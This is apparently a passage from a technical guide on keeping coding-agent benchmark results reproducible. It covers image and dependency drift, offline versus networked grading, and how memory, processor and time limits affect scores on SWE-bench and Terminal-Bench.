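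Benchmark builders can avoid this problem by publishing prebuilt images. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of tasks for training coding agents, supplies images for more than 36,000 tasks, but only installation instructions and other details for over 100,000 more. Anyone using the tasks without images has to build the environments themselves, with whatever packages are available at the time.

Published images can change too, because maintainers can upload a new image under an old name. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, checked the SWE-bench images for 200 tasks and found that in August 2026 the maintainers had replaced all 200 images labelled "latest". An evaluator who downloaded them in July and another who did so in September would have tested agents on different images with the same names.

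An unchanged image can still stop working if it relies on a server that has shut down. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from public recordings of terminal sessions. About 10% of its tasks use old versions of Linux, such as Ubuntu 16.04 and CentOS 6, whose package repositories have been retired. The usual installation commands fail on these images, so the harness cannot install agents that need extra software inside the container. Terminus-2, the harness's own agent, needs only a working shell. With both agents running Claude Opus 4.7, 43 of 200 trials failed before OpenHands could start, compared with seven for Terminus-2. The retired repositories were the main reason that agents needing extra software had higher error rates. This drift therefore distorts comparisons between agents as well as lowering scores.

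Some tests fetch a web page. Two SWE-bench tasks from the documentation tool Sphinx include required tests that contact an external address. If the page moves or the container has no network access, these tests fail for every patch.

A change in the date can make tests fail even if nothing else outside the container changes. A test that uses a security certificate valid until December 2025, or expects a page footer to show the year 2025, will start to fail in January 2026.

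Maintainers also revise the lists of required tests. In August 2026, SWE-bench's maintainers removed one test from the PASS_TO_PASS list of an Astropy task. Ding and colleagues found that an older copy of SWE-bench Verified, which some software still loads, kept the test. A patch that fails only this test counts as solved under the updated list and unsolved under the older copy.

Drift can also raise scores. In the Terminal-Bench task overfull-hbox, a broken environment build left the tests without the correct answer to compare against, so incorrect solutions passed. Buchanan and colleagues report that the average pass rate across agents fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. An evaluator who looked only for correct solutions that fail could miss a fault like this.

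### What pinning fixes and what it leaves open

*Pinning* a dependency means specifying exactly which version to use. The lines below show two ways to request a Python library:

```text
requests>=2.20      # accepts any later release
requests==2.31.0    # accepts only this release
```

The second line fixes the version of requests but not the versions of the packages that requests needs. Version 2.31.0 of requests works with many releases of urllib3, for example, so a new build could still install a different one. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies. It can also list a hash of each package, which is a short code computed from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the file gives a different hash.

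An image has both a tag, which is a name that its maintainers can reassign, and a *digest*, which is a hash of its contents:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.11                   # a tag
FROM python@sha256:<64 characters> # a digest
```

Requesting an image by digest returns either exactly the same files or an error. The evaluator should pin the finished task image rather than only its base image. A build recipe that starts from a pinned base image may still install system packages from the internet, so rebuilding it can give a different result.

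*Vendoring* means storing copies of the dependencies with the task, either in the image or on a local server, so they can be installed without an outside connection. Unlike specifying a version number, vendoring protects against packages disappearing.

| Measure | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of one package | That package's release | Its own dependencies, system libraries and build tools |
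| Lock file with hashes | Version and contents of every listed package | System packages, and whether the server still offers the files |
| Image pinned by digest | Every file in the image | Downloads while the container runs, the date, the host machine, and tests or harness code stored elsewhere |
| Vendored dependencies | The stored copies | Packages that nobody stored, websites and the date |

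Buchanan and colleagues removed external dependencies where they could and pinned the rest. Removal is safer because a pinned version can still disappear from its server. However, freezing everything makes the task less like current software over time.

### Re-running 1,929 archived evaluations

Ding and colleagues studied whether such changes would overturn conclusions drawn from old results. They used the public archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and compares the resulting versions by their scores on SWE-bench Verified. The archive holds 245 versions and 6,006 evaluations, each recording whether one version solved one task. The best version solved 100 of 200 tasks, and the next best version tested on all 200 solved 87. The agent's developers also ran two reduced systems. The best version without self-improvement solved 23 of 59 tasks, and the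 best without open-ended exploration, which lets the system branch from older versions, solved 14 of 60.

The researchers re-executed 1,929 evaluations from 15 versions, including every version with results on the full set and the top three from each of the three systems. They ran the tests on each saved patch six times in fresh containers without network access, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor. Because they reused the saved patches, agent variation could not affect the results. They fixed their protocol and predictions before the main data collection.

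Verdicts on the saved patches were very stable. Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave mixed verdicts across the three normal runs, and both came from the same Sphinx task. Because many evaluations cover the same tasks, they are not independent. Counting by task gives one unstable task out of 200, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 2.35% on the share of unstable tasks. Treating the evaluations as independent would give an upper limit of 0.33% on the share of unstable evaluations.

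Restricting the processor made little difference. With a quarter of a processor, the majority verdict differed from the normal one only for the same two evaluations. None of the 11,574 runs hit the time or memory limit. These runs graded finished patches, and the tests had enough time to finish even on a slow machine, so the result does not show how an agent would perform if its own commands ran that slowly. The researchers also caution that three runs under a single restricted setting cannot isolate the effect of processor load.

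Disagreement with the archive was more common. In 23 evaluations (1.19%), all six new verdicts were the same but contradicted the archived one.

| Evaluations | Source | Archived verdict | New verdict | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | One Astropy task | Unsolved | Solved | Maintainers had dropped a required test |
| 9 | Two Sphinx tasks | Solved | Unsolved | Tests fetch a web address, and the new runs had no network |
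| 7 | One Django task | Unsolved | Solved | Unknown |

The nine Sphinx disagreements came from how the researchers ran the tests, so an evaluator without network access could get them on the first day if the benchmark's developers had network access. The seven Astropy disagreements came from a change in the grading rules. None of the 23 disagreements had a confirmed connection to a changed package.

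A co-author repeated all 11,574 runs on a second machine, and 99.49% of the verdicts matched those from the first. The seven Django patches had passed all 42 runs on the first machine but failed all 42 on the second, with database errors like those in the archive. Both machines used the same images and patches, so pinning them was not enough to guarantee the same verdict. The machines or the software running the containers may have differed, but the researchers did not find the cause or determine which verdict was correct.

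They then tried newly rebuilt images on the second machine. The majority verdict changed for 16 evaluations (0.83%), or about one for each agent version. Eight were Astropy patches that had failed every run in the old images and passed every run in the new ones. The old images used the test runner pytest 7.4.0 and the new ones used 7.1.2, and the old logs contained errors from the test suite. The change in pytest version is a plausible cause, but other parts of the images had changed too. The other eight involved unstable or timing-sensitive tests.

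In all these comparisons, the same agent version remained the best and the three systems stayed in the same order. At most, the unstable Sphinx task cut the best version's lead from 13 tasks to 12. The rankings held partly because the margins were large and partly by luck in where the disagreements fell. Seven changed verdicts could have reversed the order of the top two systems if all had favoured the best version without self-improvement, which would then have solved 30 of 59 tasks (50.8%). Of the 23 disagreements, 22 affected the full system and none affected the system without self-improvement. The gains and losses cancelled out for both the best version of the full system and its runner-up.

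The researchers limit their conclusion to these final choices. They took the archive's history as fixed and kept the old scores for every evaluation they did not rerun. But the Darwin Gödel Machine used scores while running to select which versions to develop further. A different verdict early on could have led it to develop different agents, and rerunning the final patches cannot show whether it would have. The researchers also did not test close decisions, since they knew before they began that the margins were wide. All the re-executed patches came from Django, Sphinx and Astropy. An evaluator comparing two agents one percentage point apart could not use this evidence to dismiss a 0.83% change in verdicts.

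### Grading with or without a network

Cutting off the network during grading prevents changes on remote servers from affecting verdicts. Cutting it off while the agent works also prevents the agent from looking up the answer. In benchmarks built from public projects, the real repair is online. Ding and colleagues cite a report on DSec, a system for training agents in containers, that describes agents using package servers to retrieve code from GitHub. The evaluator can set network access separately for the attempt and for grading.

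However, offline grading can reject correct work. The Go language's tools download missing packages when they build a program, and some Go tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the company Scale AI, download packages during testing. Even the reference solutions to these tasks can fail without a network, although Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes environments that contain all dependencies and run the tests "out-of-the-box".

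To measure the risk, Ding and colleagues took 120 tasks from the first version of SWE-bench Pro and replayed up to four patches per task that the official evaluation had accepted. They graded each patch three times under each of three conditions. The first imitated a networked grader by using a local mirror to supply the Go packages that the patch requested. The second used the benchmark's offline option, with only the packages in the image. The third was also offline but restored the patch's own packages, except for versions of the project under repair, since a later version might contain the answer.

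Of 312 patches, 281 met the conditions for a valid comparison, and the offline option rejected none of them. But the option changed the available packages only for the 59 Go patches. The other 222, in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, ran under identical conditions each time, so they could not show any effect.

As with a test that passes many times in a row, finding no rejections among 59 patches only sets an upper limit on the risk, which is 4.95% with 95% confidence if the patches are independent. The researchers had planned to test for a loss rate of 3% or more, and their result neither supported nor excluded one. They would have needed 99 independent Go patches without a rejection to bring the limit below 3%.

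Even the 4.95% limit is optimistic, because the 59 patches came from only 25 tasks and patches for the same task often need the same packages. The upper limit on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%. Another 13 Go patches were excluded because they or their tasks did not meet the conditions for a valid comparison. Counting all 13 as rejections would raise the upper limit on the rejection rate per patch to 27.17%.

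The researchers tried to get more data from the remaining 63 Go tasks, but the result was inconclusive. Two accepted patches each failed one of three offline runs, both with a crash in Teleport, a program for secure access to servers. A reference solution crashed in the same way with its packages available, so the crash was not limited to offline runs. The researchers could not tell whether missing packages made it more likely.

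### Why the reference solution is not enough

One way to make offline grading work is to store the packages the reference solution needs. The training system Lego-RL does this for Go tasks whose reference solution changes the project's dependencies. According to its documentation, a correct patch that needs a different version of a package will not be able to download it.

Ding and colleagues reconstructed this kind of package cache for 11 tasks, chosen because their reference solutions changed a dependency. With the plain offline option, the reference solution failed on eight of them. With the cache, it passed on all 11, so a normal reference run would not have revealed any fault in the grader.

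They then graded 15 patches that other agents had written for seven of the tasks. All 15 passed under the imitation of a networked grader, but the cache caused six to fail in all three runs. Those six passed in every run once the researchers supplied the packages that the patches declared. The six patches came from four models and covered three tasks.

One of these tasks comes from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Patches from three models each added the semver library, which compares version numbers. The reference solution used neither of the two versions they chose, so the cache did not contain them. The patched program therefore failed to build during testing, and the grader recorded the same verdict as for a wrong repair.

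The researchers deliberately chose tasks where this was likely, so the six rejections out of 15 are not an estimate of how often it happens. In the ordinary samples, no accepted patch tested with such a cache failed because of it, but those samples contained only five suitable tasks, too few to rule out the problem.

A reference run is almost guaranteed to pass with a cache built from the reference solution's packages, however often the evaluator repeats it, because a missing package affects only patches that use it. Missing packages can also favour agents that write a small function themselves over agents that add a library for it, even if the instruction allowed both.

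Replaying accepted patches from several agents is a better check of a new grading setup. It needs computing time but no new human judgements, because the patches already have verdicts. If a patch that passed before now fails, its log is worth reading. The evaluator should also replay previously rejected patches, in case the new setup is more permissive and accepts them.

Supplying each patch with its own declared packages recovered all six lost verdicts, but this method has not been shown to be safe. In the main sample, one Python patch that the official evaluation had rejected passed one of three runs in the condition that restored packages. No extra packages were involved, so a flaky test is the likely explanation, but the researchers had decided in advance to count any such acceptance as a failure of their safety check.

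A third option is to leave the network on but restrict it. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, blocks sites that host code but allows package servers. Correct solutions that need different packages can then install them. However, the package servers can still change or go down, and some may offer a later release of the project that contains the fix the agent is supposed to write.

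Offline grading is the better default for tasks that need no downloads during testing, once the evaluator has replaced any websites the tests use with saved copies. Tasks whose solutions may add packages need either restricted network access or a local mirror that can serve more than the reference solution's dependencies. In both cases, every agent should have the same access.

### What SWE-bench Pro V2 changed

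Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro V2 on 22 September 2026. According to the inventory Ding and colleagues compiled two weeks later, it has new images, a new harness based on Harbor, and 642 public tasks instead of 731. Every task now has network access during grading. The maintainers report that the reference solution passes on all 642 tasks.

Networked grading should avoid the package failures that the old offline option caused. In the two samples, five Go tasks had reference solutions that failed only when offline, and V2 includes all five. But networked grading also leaves verdicts dependent on outside servers, so the perfect reference result at release could change later.

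The perfect result also doesn't show that the tests accept other correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated in July that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, including some whose tests rejected working solutions. V2 has only 12% fewer tasks than the first version, so some of these faults probably remain unless the maintainers repaired many of the tasks they kept.

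V2 is now the default version of the dataset, so a script that loads SWE-bench Pro without naming a version can run a different benchmark than it did before. If an agent had solved 400 of the original 731 tasks, dropping 89 tasks could by itself raise its score from 54.7% to as much as 62.3%. The maintainers have kept the old images and evaluator for people who need to reproduce earlier scores.

### A routine for catching drift

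Evaluators cannot prevent every change, but they can make changes visible by keeping records and repeating a few checks:

1. Record the digest of every task image, the version of the harness, the exact revision of the dataset and the software that runs the containers. Keep a copy of the images, since a digest is useless if the image has disappeared.
2. Repeat the reference and empty runs on a schedule, such as once a month, and before each new set of evaluations. Include a few plausible but wrong solutions to catch tests that have become too lenient.
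3. Save each agent's patch exactly as the harness graded it, along with the test log and verdict. Regrade a fixed selection of these patches on the same schedule, including accepted patches from several agents.
4. Keep a log of changes to the required tests, with the task, the test, the date and the reason.

Rerunning reference solutions on a schedule is a more dependable way to detect drift than asking a model to look for it. Buchanan and colleagues had language models inspect Terminal-Bench tasks for faults, but cheaper models agreed only weakly about which tasks had drifted, so the researchers relied on rerunning the reference solutions. They also recommend numbered releases with a digest for each task and a public record of changes.

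Saving the final patch matters because some systems edit the agent's patch before grading. The Darwin Gödel Machine removed changes to test files, so rerunning the agent's original patches would have tested different code from what was graded. Ding and colleagues recreated this step and checked that the size and checksum of all 6,006 patches matched the archive.

Evaluators can also regrade the saved logs without running any tests, which takes very little computing time. When Ding and colleagues did this with the original grader and a recent test list, 5,999 of the 6,006 verdicts stayed the same. The other seven came from the revised Astropy task. However, a newer version of SWE-bench's grader could not parse any of the old logs because they lacked markers it needed around the test output. After the researchers added the markers, every verdict matched the original grader's. Evaluators should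 therefore keep the old harness as well as the logs.

If a verdict has changed, the evaluator can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time:

| Check | Likely cause if the verdict changes |
|---|---|
| Regrade the old log with the current test list and grader | A revised test list or different log-reading code |
| Rerun the patch in the old image on the same machine | A flaky test, an outside server or the date |
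| Run the old image on another machine | Hardware, the operating system or container software |
| Run the current image on the same machine as the old one | Packages or settings in the image |

Each of the last three checks needs several runs, because a single changed verdict could come from a flaky test. If a package or server caused the change, the evaluator can restore the old version or store a copy. If the maintainers corrected a faulty test, the evaluator should use the corrected test and regrade the saved work of every agent in the comparison.

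## Setting memory, processor and time limits

Even with stable tests and pinned images, an agent can score differently on a machine with less memory or a slower processor. Almost no verdicts changed when Ding and colleagues regraded finished patches with a quarter of a processor, but a working agent uses far more computing resources than regrading does. It may compile programs, install packages or train models, all within limits on memory, processor use and time. Limits that are too tight cause failures unrelated to the quality of the agent's solution, while overly loose ones can make a task easier than its author intended.

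### Guaranteed allocations and hard limits

Many evaluators run their containers on Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes containers across a group of machines. Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* describes two settings for each resource. The *request* is the amount guaranteed to the container, and Kubernetes places the container only on a machine with at least that much unreserved. The *limit* is the most the container may use. A container can use more than its request, up to its limit, when the machine has spare capacity.

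The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limits. A container that has used up its processor time for the current fraction of a second must wait for the next one, so its programs run more slowly but don't stop. The kernel can't ration memory this way, so when a container tries to exceed its memory limit, the kernel usually kills one of its processes (an out-of-memory, or OOM, kill).

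An out-of-memory (OOM) kill doesn't always end the trial. NVIDIA's *Debugging OpenSandbox Sandboxes*, a guide to one system for running agents in containers, distinguishes two cases. If the kernel kills only a program that the agent started, such as a compiler, the agent usually sees "Killed" and exit code 137, and can try again with a smaller job. If the kernel kills everything in the container, the trial ends.

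According to the Kubernetes documentation, a container that exceeds its memory limit may keep running until the kernel detects a shortage of memory, so the same brief excess can end one trial but not another.

Setting the request and the limit to the same value leaves no room for such an excess. Suppose a task's author specifies 2 GB of memory. The agent's work normally needs 1.5 GB, but linking a large program takes 2.3 GB for a few seconds. If both settings are 2 GB, the kernel can kill the container during those seconds, although the agent was doing nothing wrong. A higher limit avoids this:

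```yaml
resources:
  requests:
    memory: 2G    # guaranteed to the container
  limits:
    memory: 6G    # the kernel may kill processes above this
```

An evaluator can make the two values equal without meaning to. If someone sets a limit and no request, Kubernetes normally copies the limit into the request. Harbor's *Managing Resources* describes a similar trap. A Harbor task file has one value for memory and one for processors, and the evaluator chooses how to apply them:

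| Harbor policy | Guaranteed allocation | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| `guarantee` | The task's value | The task's value |
| `limit` | None | The task's value |
| `request` | The task's value | None |
| `auto` | Provider's default | Provider's default |
| `ignore` | Harbor passes no value | Harbor passes no value |

The `guarantee` policy gives the container no headroom, although its name suggests a safe choice. No policy turns a single value of 2 GB into a guarantee of 2 GB and a limit of 6 GB. Under `auto`, the result depends on the provider (the company or software that supplies the containers), so two people can run the same task file under different limits.

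Headroom above the requested memory can leave a machine short, because Kubernetes uses only requests to determine how many containers fit. A machine with 64 GB of memory has room for 32 containers that each request 2 GB, ignoring what the system itself needs. If each has a limit of 6 GB, they could together try to use 192 GB. When memory runs short, Kubernetes is likely to evict containers that are using more than they requested. NVIDIA's *OpenSandbox Best Practices* recommends low requests, so that many containers fit on each machine, and limits based on the highest use observed. An evaluator who wants comparable scores, though, should request at least the full amount in the task's specification. Otherwise, the memory available to a trial depends on how much other containers on the machine are using.

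Raising the memory limit is sometimes the wrong fix. Many build tools start one job per processor they detect, all at once, and on some clusters they detect every processor in the machine rather than the container's share. In NVIDIA's example, a container limited to four processors reports 192. A build that starts 192 compilers can exhaust a memory limit that would have been ample for four, and the problem gets worse on larger machines.

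This kind of fault affected caffe-cifar-10, a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task. Buchanan and colleagues describe how the AI company Z.ai reduced the number of processors visible to the task so that parallel builds no longer ran out of memory. Z.ai also repaired the other tasks' environments, for example by installing a package whose absence had crashed the Claude Code scaffold. It reported that these repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

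### Six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0

While preparing to run Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Kubernetes, Anthropic noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task. Both were effects of using the memory and processor capacity that the benchmark recommends for each task as both the guarantee and the limit. The leaderboard's maintainers used a different provider, which let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

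To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six settings. The strictest, called 1x, kept the recommended figures as both guarantee and limit, and the most generous had no cap. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. Anthropic gave the most detail about three of the settings:

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Change in pass rate from 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
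| 3x | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

An *infrastructure error* is a trial that ends because the container, network or model service failed. The error rate fell at every step, and the drop from 1x to 3x was too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the setting had no effect. The change in pass rate between 1x and 3x was no larger than often occurs between identical runs (p = 0.40).

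Removing more than half of the errors hardly changed the score. Between 1x and 3x, the error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, which would have raised the pass rate by the same amount if every trial that no longer crashed had succeeded. The pass rates in this range differed by just under 2 points. Anthropic found that most of the trials that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the memory limit while exploring and was not on the way to a correct solution.

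Above 3x, the error rate fell by only another 1.6 points, while the pass rate rose by almost 4. Trials rescued from infrastructure errors can explain at most 1.6 points of that gain, so most of it must have come from trials that ended without an infrastructure error at 3x but with a wrong or unfinished answer. Anthropic attributes this to the extra resources, which let the agent install large packages, start expensive programs and run test suites that need a lot of memory. Results improved markedly on tasks such as compile-compcert, which involves compiling a C compiler. Fewer OOM kills of single programs probably contributed too, since an agent whose compiler is killed may settle for a weaker approach and finish normally.

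The results suggest that extra resources mainly prevented spurious failures up to about three times the specification, and mainly made the benchmark easier beyond that. The boundary is approximate, because the pass rate could have risen by a point or two by 3x without the change being detected. Anthropic also didn't publish separate results for memory and processors. An agent with more processors finishes its commands sooner, so some of the gain without a cap may have come from trials that would otherwise have run out of time.

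Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench tasks, running each task ten times at each setting. The score again rose with memory, but it was only 1.54 percentage points higher at five times the baseline. With 2,270 trials per setting, chance alone could produce a difference of about a point, so this result is weaker evidence than the one from Terminal-Bench. One would also expect a smaller effect on SWE-bench, since fixing a bug in a Python project seldom needs much memory.

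Anthropic repeated the main experiment with other Claude models. More resources helped each of them, though by different amounts. Anthropic saw similar trends in other companies' models but did not test them rigorously.

These unequal gains could change which model scores higher. On bn-fit-modify, a network-fitting task, only some models install large packages, so raising the memory limit helps only those models.

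### When the specification is too small

Resources above a task's specification are unearned help only if the specification was right. Terminal-Bench's contributors based their specifications on the resources they had used themselves, and sometimes set them too low. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers reported that eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Some of these approaches were reference solutions and others came from leading models.

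Buchanan and colleagues, who led the repairs for version 2.1, set a minimum they call a feasibility floor. The reference solution and the tests must run reliably, and the limit that was causing trouble must be at least 1.5 times their observed usage. If a reference solution uses 4 GB and takes 20 minutes including grading, the task should allow at least 6 GB and 30 minutes.

For three tasks, the maintainers changed only the resource limits, so the pass rates before and after give some idea of the effect:

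| Task | Limits raised | Pass rate in 2.0 | Pass rate in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| crack-7z-hash | Time and memory | 75.0% | 86.7% |
| gpt2-codegolf | Memory | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| torch-pipeline-parallelism | Memory | 8.3% | 10.0% |

These are averages over all the agents tested. The two smaller rises could easily be due to chance, and only the first is large enough to suggest that many good attempts had failed because of the old limits. In caffe-cifar-10, the pass rate rose from 5.0% to 69.2%, but the maintainers also revised the instruction, the environment and the tests.

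A feasibility floor ensures that the reference solution's approach can run, but it may still exclude others. A correct solution that uses a heavier library could need five times as much memory. Buchanan and colleagues considered tuning the limits for each task but decided against it because it would have required repeated experiments and more subjective choices. They also wanted to keep each task about as hard as its contributor intended.

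### What uses up a time limit

Most benchmarks also stop an agent after a fixed period of real time, known as wall-clock time. The clock runs while the model generates text, commands run, and the agent waits for a busy server, so the agent controls only some of the time it uses.

Suppose an agent has a time limit of 600 seconds. It makes 40 calls to a model, each producing 500 tokens, and its commands take 120 seconds in total. The table shows what happens to the same sequence of actions under three conditions.

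| Conditions | Model time | Command time | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens per second, normal processor | 400 s | 120 s | 520 s | Finishes |
| 40 tokens per second, normal processor | 500 s | 120 s | 620 s | Times out |
| 50 tokens per second, half the processor time | 400 s | 240 s | 640 s | Times out |

A model service that generates text 20% more slowly can turn a success into a timeout. A company that tests its own model can reserve hardware to avoid this, but outside evaluators share the service with other customers and, as Anthropic points out, can't easily do the same.

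Running more trials at once has a similar effect. When several containers compete for a busy processor, Kubernetes typically divides the time in proportion to their requests, so each container's share shrinks towards its guarantee. The trials may also compete for the evaluator's allowance of model calls. An evaluator who raises the number of parallel trials from four to forty to finish sooner may therefore get more timeouts. Harbor's *Configs* gives a default of four trials at a time, but evaluators can change this in the job file, and readers of a score can't know the value used unless the evaluator publishes it.

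Processor limits can slow programs down without causing an obvious error. NVIDIA measures this with the throttling ratio, which is the time programs spent waiting for their processor allowance divided by the total of that waiting time and the processor time they used. If a program used 60 seconds of processor time and waited for 40, the ratio is 40%. NVIDIA treats a ratio above roughly 30% as a sign that commands are running much slower than they appear to. A container close to its memory limit can also slow down, because the kernel has to keep freeing memory.

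### OB-1 and the thirty-minute limit

In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a result for its agent OB-1 that seemed to put it at the top of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OpenBlock had given the agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks then had a five-minute limit. The change lengthened the limit for 75 tasks, shortened it for three and left two unchanged.

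The maintainers compared this to giving one student more time in an exam. They believed the company had acted in good faith, but they replaced the score with a footnote and asked for a new submission. They also clarified their rules and wrote a checklist for approving results. By the next day, OpenBlock had resubmitted scores with the correct limits, and OB-1 had returned to first place.

OB-1 therefore didn't need the longer limit to lead, but nobody could have known this from the original submission. A run with longer limits doesn't show what an agent would have achieved in five minutes, unless the evaluator recorded when each trial finished and the agent's behaviour didn't depend on the limit. An agent that knows it has half an hour may choose a slower, more thorough approach from the start.

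### Giving agents up to 32 times as long

Buchanan and colleagues tested the effect of time limits more directly. They first ran agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 with the normal limits. Because of the cost, they then gave only some of those agents more time, up to 32 times the normal limit, which turns 15 minutes into eight hours. Agents could stop as soon as they had finished.

With the normal limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1, over half of all failed trials ended in a timeout. The share was 68% for agents using Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold and 18% for those using Google's Gemini CLI. These figures don't fairly compare the scaffolds, because each ran with different models. Some of the weaker combinations of model and scaffold, such as the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B with Terminus-2, timed out much more often than they finished with a wrong answer.

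At the normal time limits, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than with the Terminus-2 scaffold, a gap as large as many differences between models. Most of the gap disappeared when the time limits were 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

| Model | Gap between Codex and Terminus-2, normal limits | Gap with limits extended to 32x |
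|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | About 20 points | Mostly closed |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 points | 5 points |

Buchanan and colleagues conclude that Codex's advantage was mostly speed. With enough time, the same model could solve most of the same tasks through either scaffold. This is the most natural reading, but two other things may have contributed. An agent with more time can also check its work and try again, rather than just do the same work more slowly. And if both agents solve nearly everything they can be expected to solve, their scores will be close whatever caused the original gap.

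Timeouts almost vanished at the longest limits for most models, but Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B levelled off at a lower share of tasks solved than the leading models. A timeout is therefore weak evidence about an agent's ability, because some agents would have succeeded with another hour and others would still have failed.

Another plot shows how many tasks the agents had solved at least once as their budgets grew. GLM 5.1, an open model from Z.ai that ran with Claude Code, solved a high share of tasks at least once in much less time than the others. GPT-5.4 also reached a high share, but it generated more tokens. A single score at one limit doesn't show this difference, and GLM 5.1's speed affects that score heavily when the time limit is short but hardly at all when it is long.

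### For and against tight limits

Anthropic considers efficiency a legitimate thing to test. People who use coding agents pay for computing time and wait for results, so an agent that solves a problem in five minutes with little memory is more useful than one that needs an hour and a large server. Limits can also be part of the problem itself, as when a programmer has to fit software into a small device's memory. Agents that write lean code quickly do well under tight limits, while agents that rely on heavyweight tools do better under generous ones.

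However, a tight limit may not measure the agent's efficiency, especially if it is a wall-clock limit, because the same agent taking the same actions can pass at night and time out on a busy afternoon. A low score might reflect the model service, the evaluator's hardware or the number of parallel trials. Limits can also make a difference in speed look like a difference in ability. In the scaffold results, GPT-5.4 mostly solved tasks sooner with Codex, but someone who saw only the scores at the normal limits would probably have concluded that it could solve many more of them.

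Tight limits make much more sense for memory than for time. An agent's memory use depends mainly on the programs it chooses to run, and any evaluator can impose the same limit, provided that brief spikes don't count against the agent. Wall-clock time depends too much on other people's equipment. Evaluators who want to measure efficiency can give agents plenty of time and report the tokens, cost or number of steps they used. These measures are imperfect because, for instance, models divide text into tokens differently and companies change their prices. But unlike wall-clock time, the number of tokens in a given series of answers doesn't depend on how busy the server is.

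If a time limit is likely to matter, the agent should know what it is. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has given agents their time limit. An agent that knows it has ten minutes left can save a working version before trying to improve it. Saving early can affect the score even if the agent runs out of time, because Terminal-Bench's harness still grades the container as the agent left it. In Buchanan and colleagues' experiments, 11.8% of the graded timed-out trials passed.

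Some projects set no limits. In June 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers introduced Terminal-Bench Challenges, in which an agent builds an entire large program, such as a graphics renderer, with no restriction on time, memory or processors. Each challenge is a benchmark of its own that can take days and cost more than $1,000. An evaluator running several trials of each of dozens of tasks still needs a time limit, since a stuck agent might never stop, but the limit can be long enough that it almost never affects a trial that is making progress.

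### Calibrating the limits

The evaluator can find suitable limits by experiment, before comparing any agents:

1. Run each task's reference solution and tests on the machines intended for the evaluation. Record their highest memory use and the time they take, and set the guaranteed memory and the time limit to at least 1.5 times those figures.
2. Run several agents with far more memory, processor capacity and time than they should need. Include one that tends to install large packages and one that is slow.
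3. Repeat these runs at several lower settings, such as one, two, three and five times the guaranteed amounts. Change memory, processors and time separately if the budget allows. Spread the trials for each setting over different days and times, so that a slow afternoon doesn't affect only one of them.
4. For each agent, compare the pass rates, infrastructure errors and timeouts at each setting, and look for a range in which the pass rate stays level.
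5. Choose the limits, apply them to every agent, and publish them with the scores.

The kernel keeps most of the necessary figures in small text files, which the harness can save at the end of each trial. NVIDIA lists the useful ones:

```text
memory.peak      highest memory use since the container started
memory.events    includes the number of processes killed
cpu.stat         includes time spent waiting for processor time
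```

If kills are concentrated in a few tasks, the cause may be agent code running out of control or a build starting too many parallel jobs. If they are spread evenly across tasks, the limit is probably too low for the whole benchmark.

The fourth step needs many trials. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, each task is worth 1.1 percentage points, so a single run at each setting can't show whether a difference of two points is real. With too few trials, scores will seem steady across almost any range of limits, and the evaluator may then choose a limit that affects them.

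Anthropic recommends a ceiling at which scores are within noise of those at the floor, which suits an evaluator who wants to preserve the task's original difficulty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this rule led to a limit of three times the specification, which prevented about two thirds of the infrastructure errors while keeping some pressure on the agent to use resources carefully. An evaluator who wants limits to have no influence on the score would instead need a ceiling at which scores are within noise of those with no cap. Three times the specification would fail this test on the same data, because the pass rate was almost 4 points higher without a cap. The published description should state which rule the evaluator used.

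A benchmark report should give the guaranteed resources and hard limits for each task, the provider, and how the provider enforces them, because "4 GB of memory" could mean a guarantee, a limit or both. According to the references that Buchanan and colleagues list, Anthropic's published Terminal-Bench 2.0 result for Claude Opus 4.6 used a guarantee equal to the specified amount and a limit of three times that amount. Another evaluator could reproduce the memory settings from this information, but not the speed of the model service.

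Readers need to know the time limit, any multiplier applied to it and the number of parallel trials. Harbor has separate time multipliers for building the environment, setting up the agent, running the agent and grading, and it lets the evaluator replace a task's limit. Its `--print-config` option shows the settings a job will use, so the evaluator can publish that output with the score. Publishing it would have made OpenBlock's 30-minute limit obvious.

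### The eight-hour limit in Terminal-Bench 4.0

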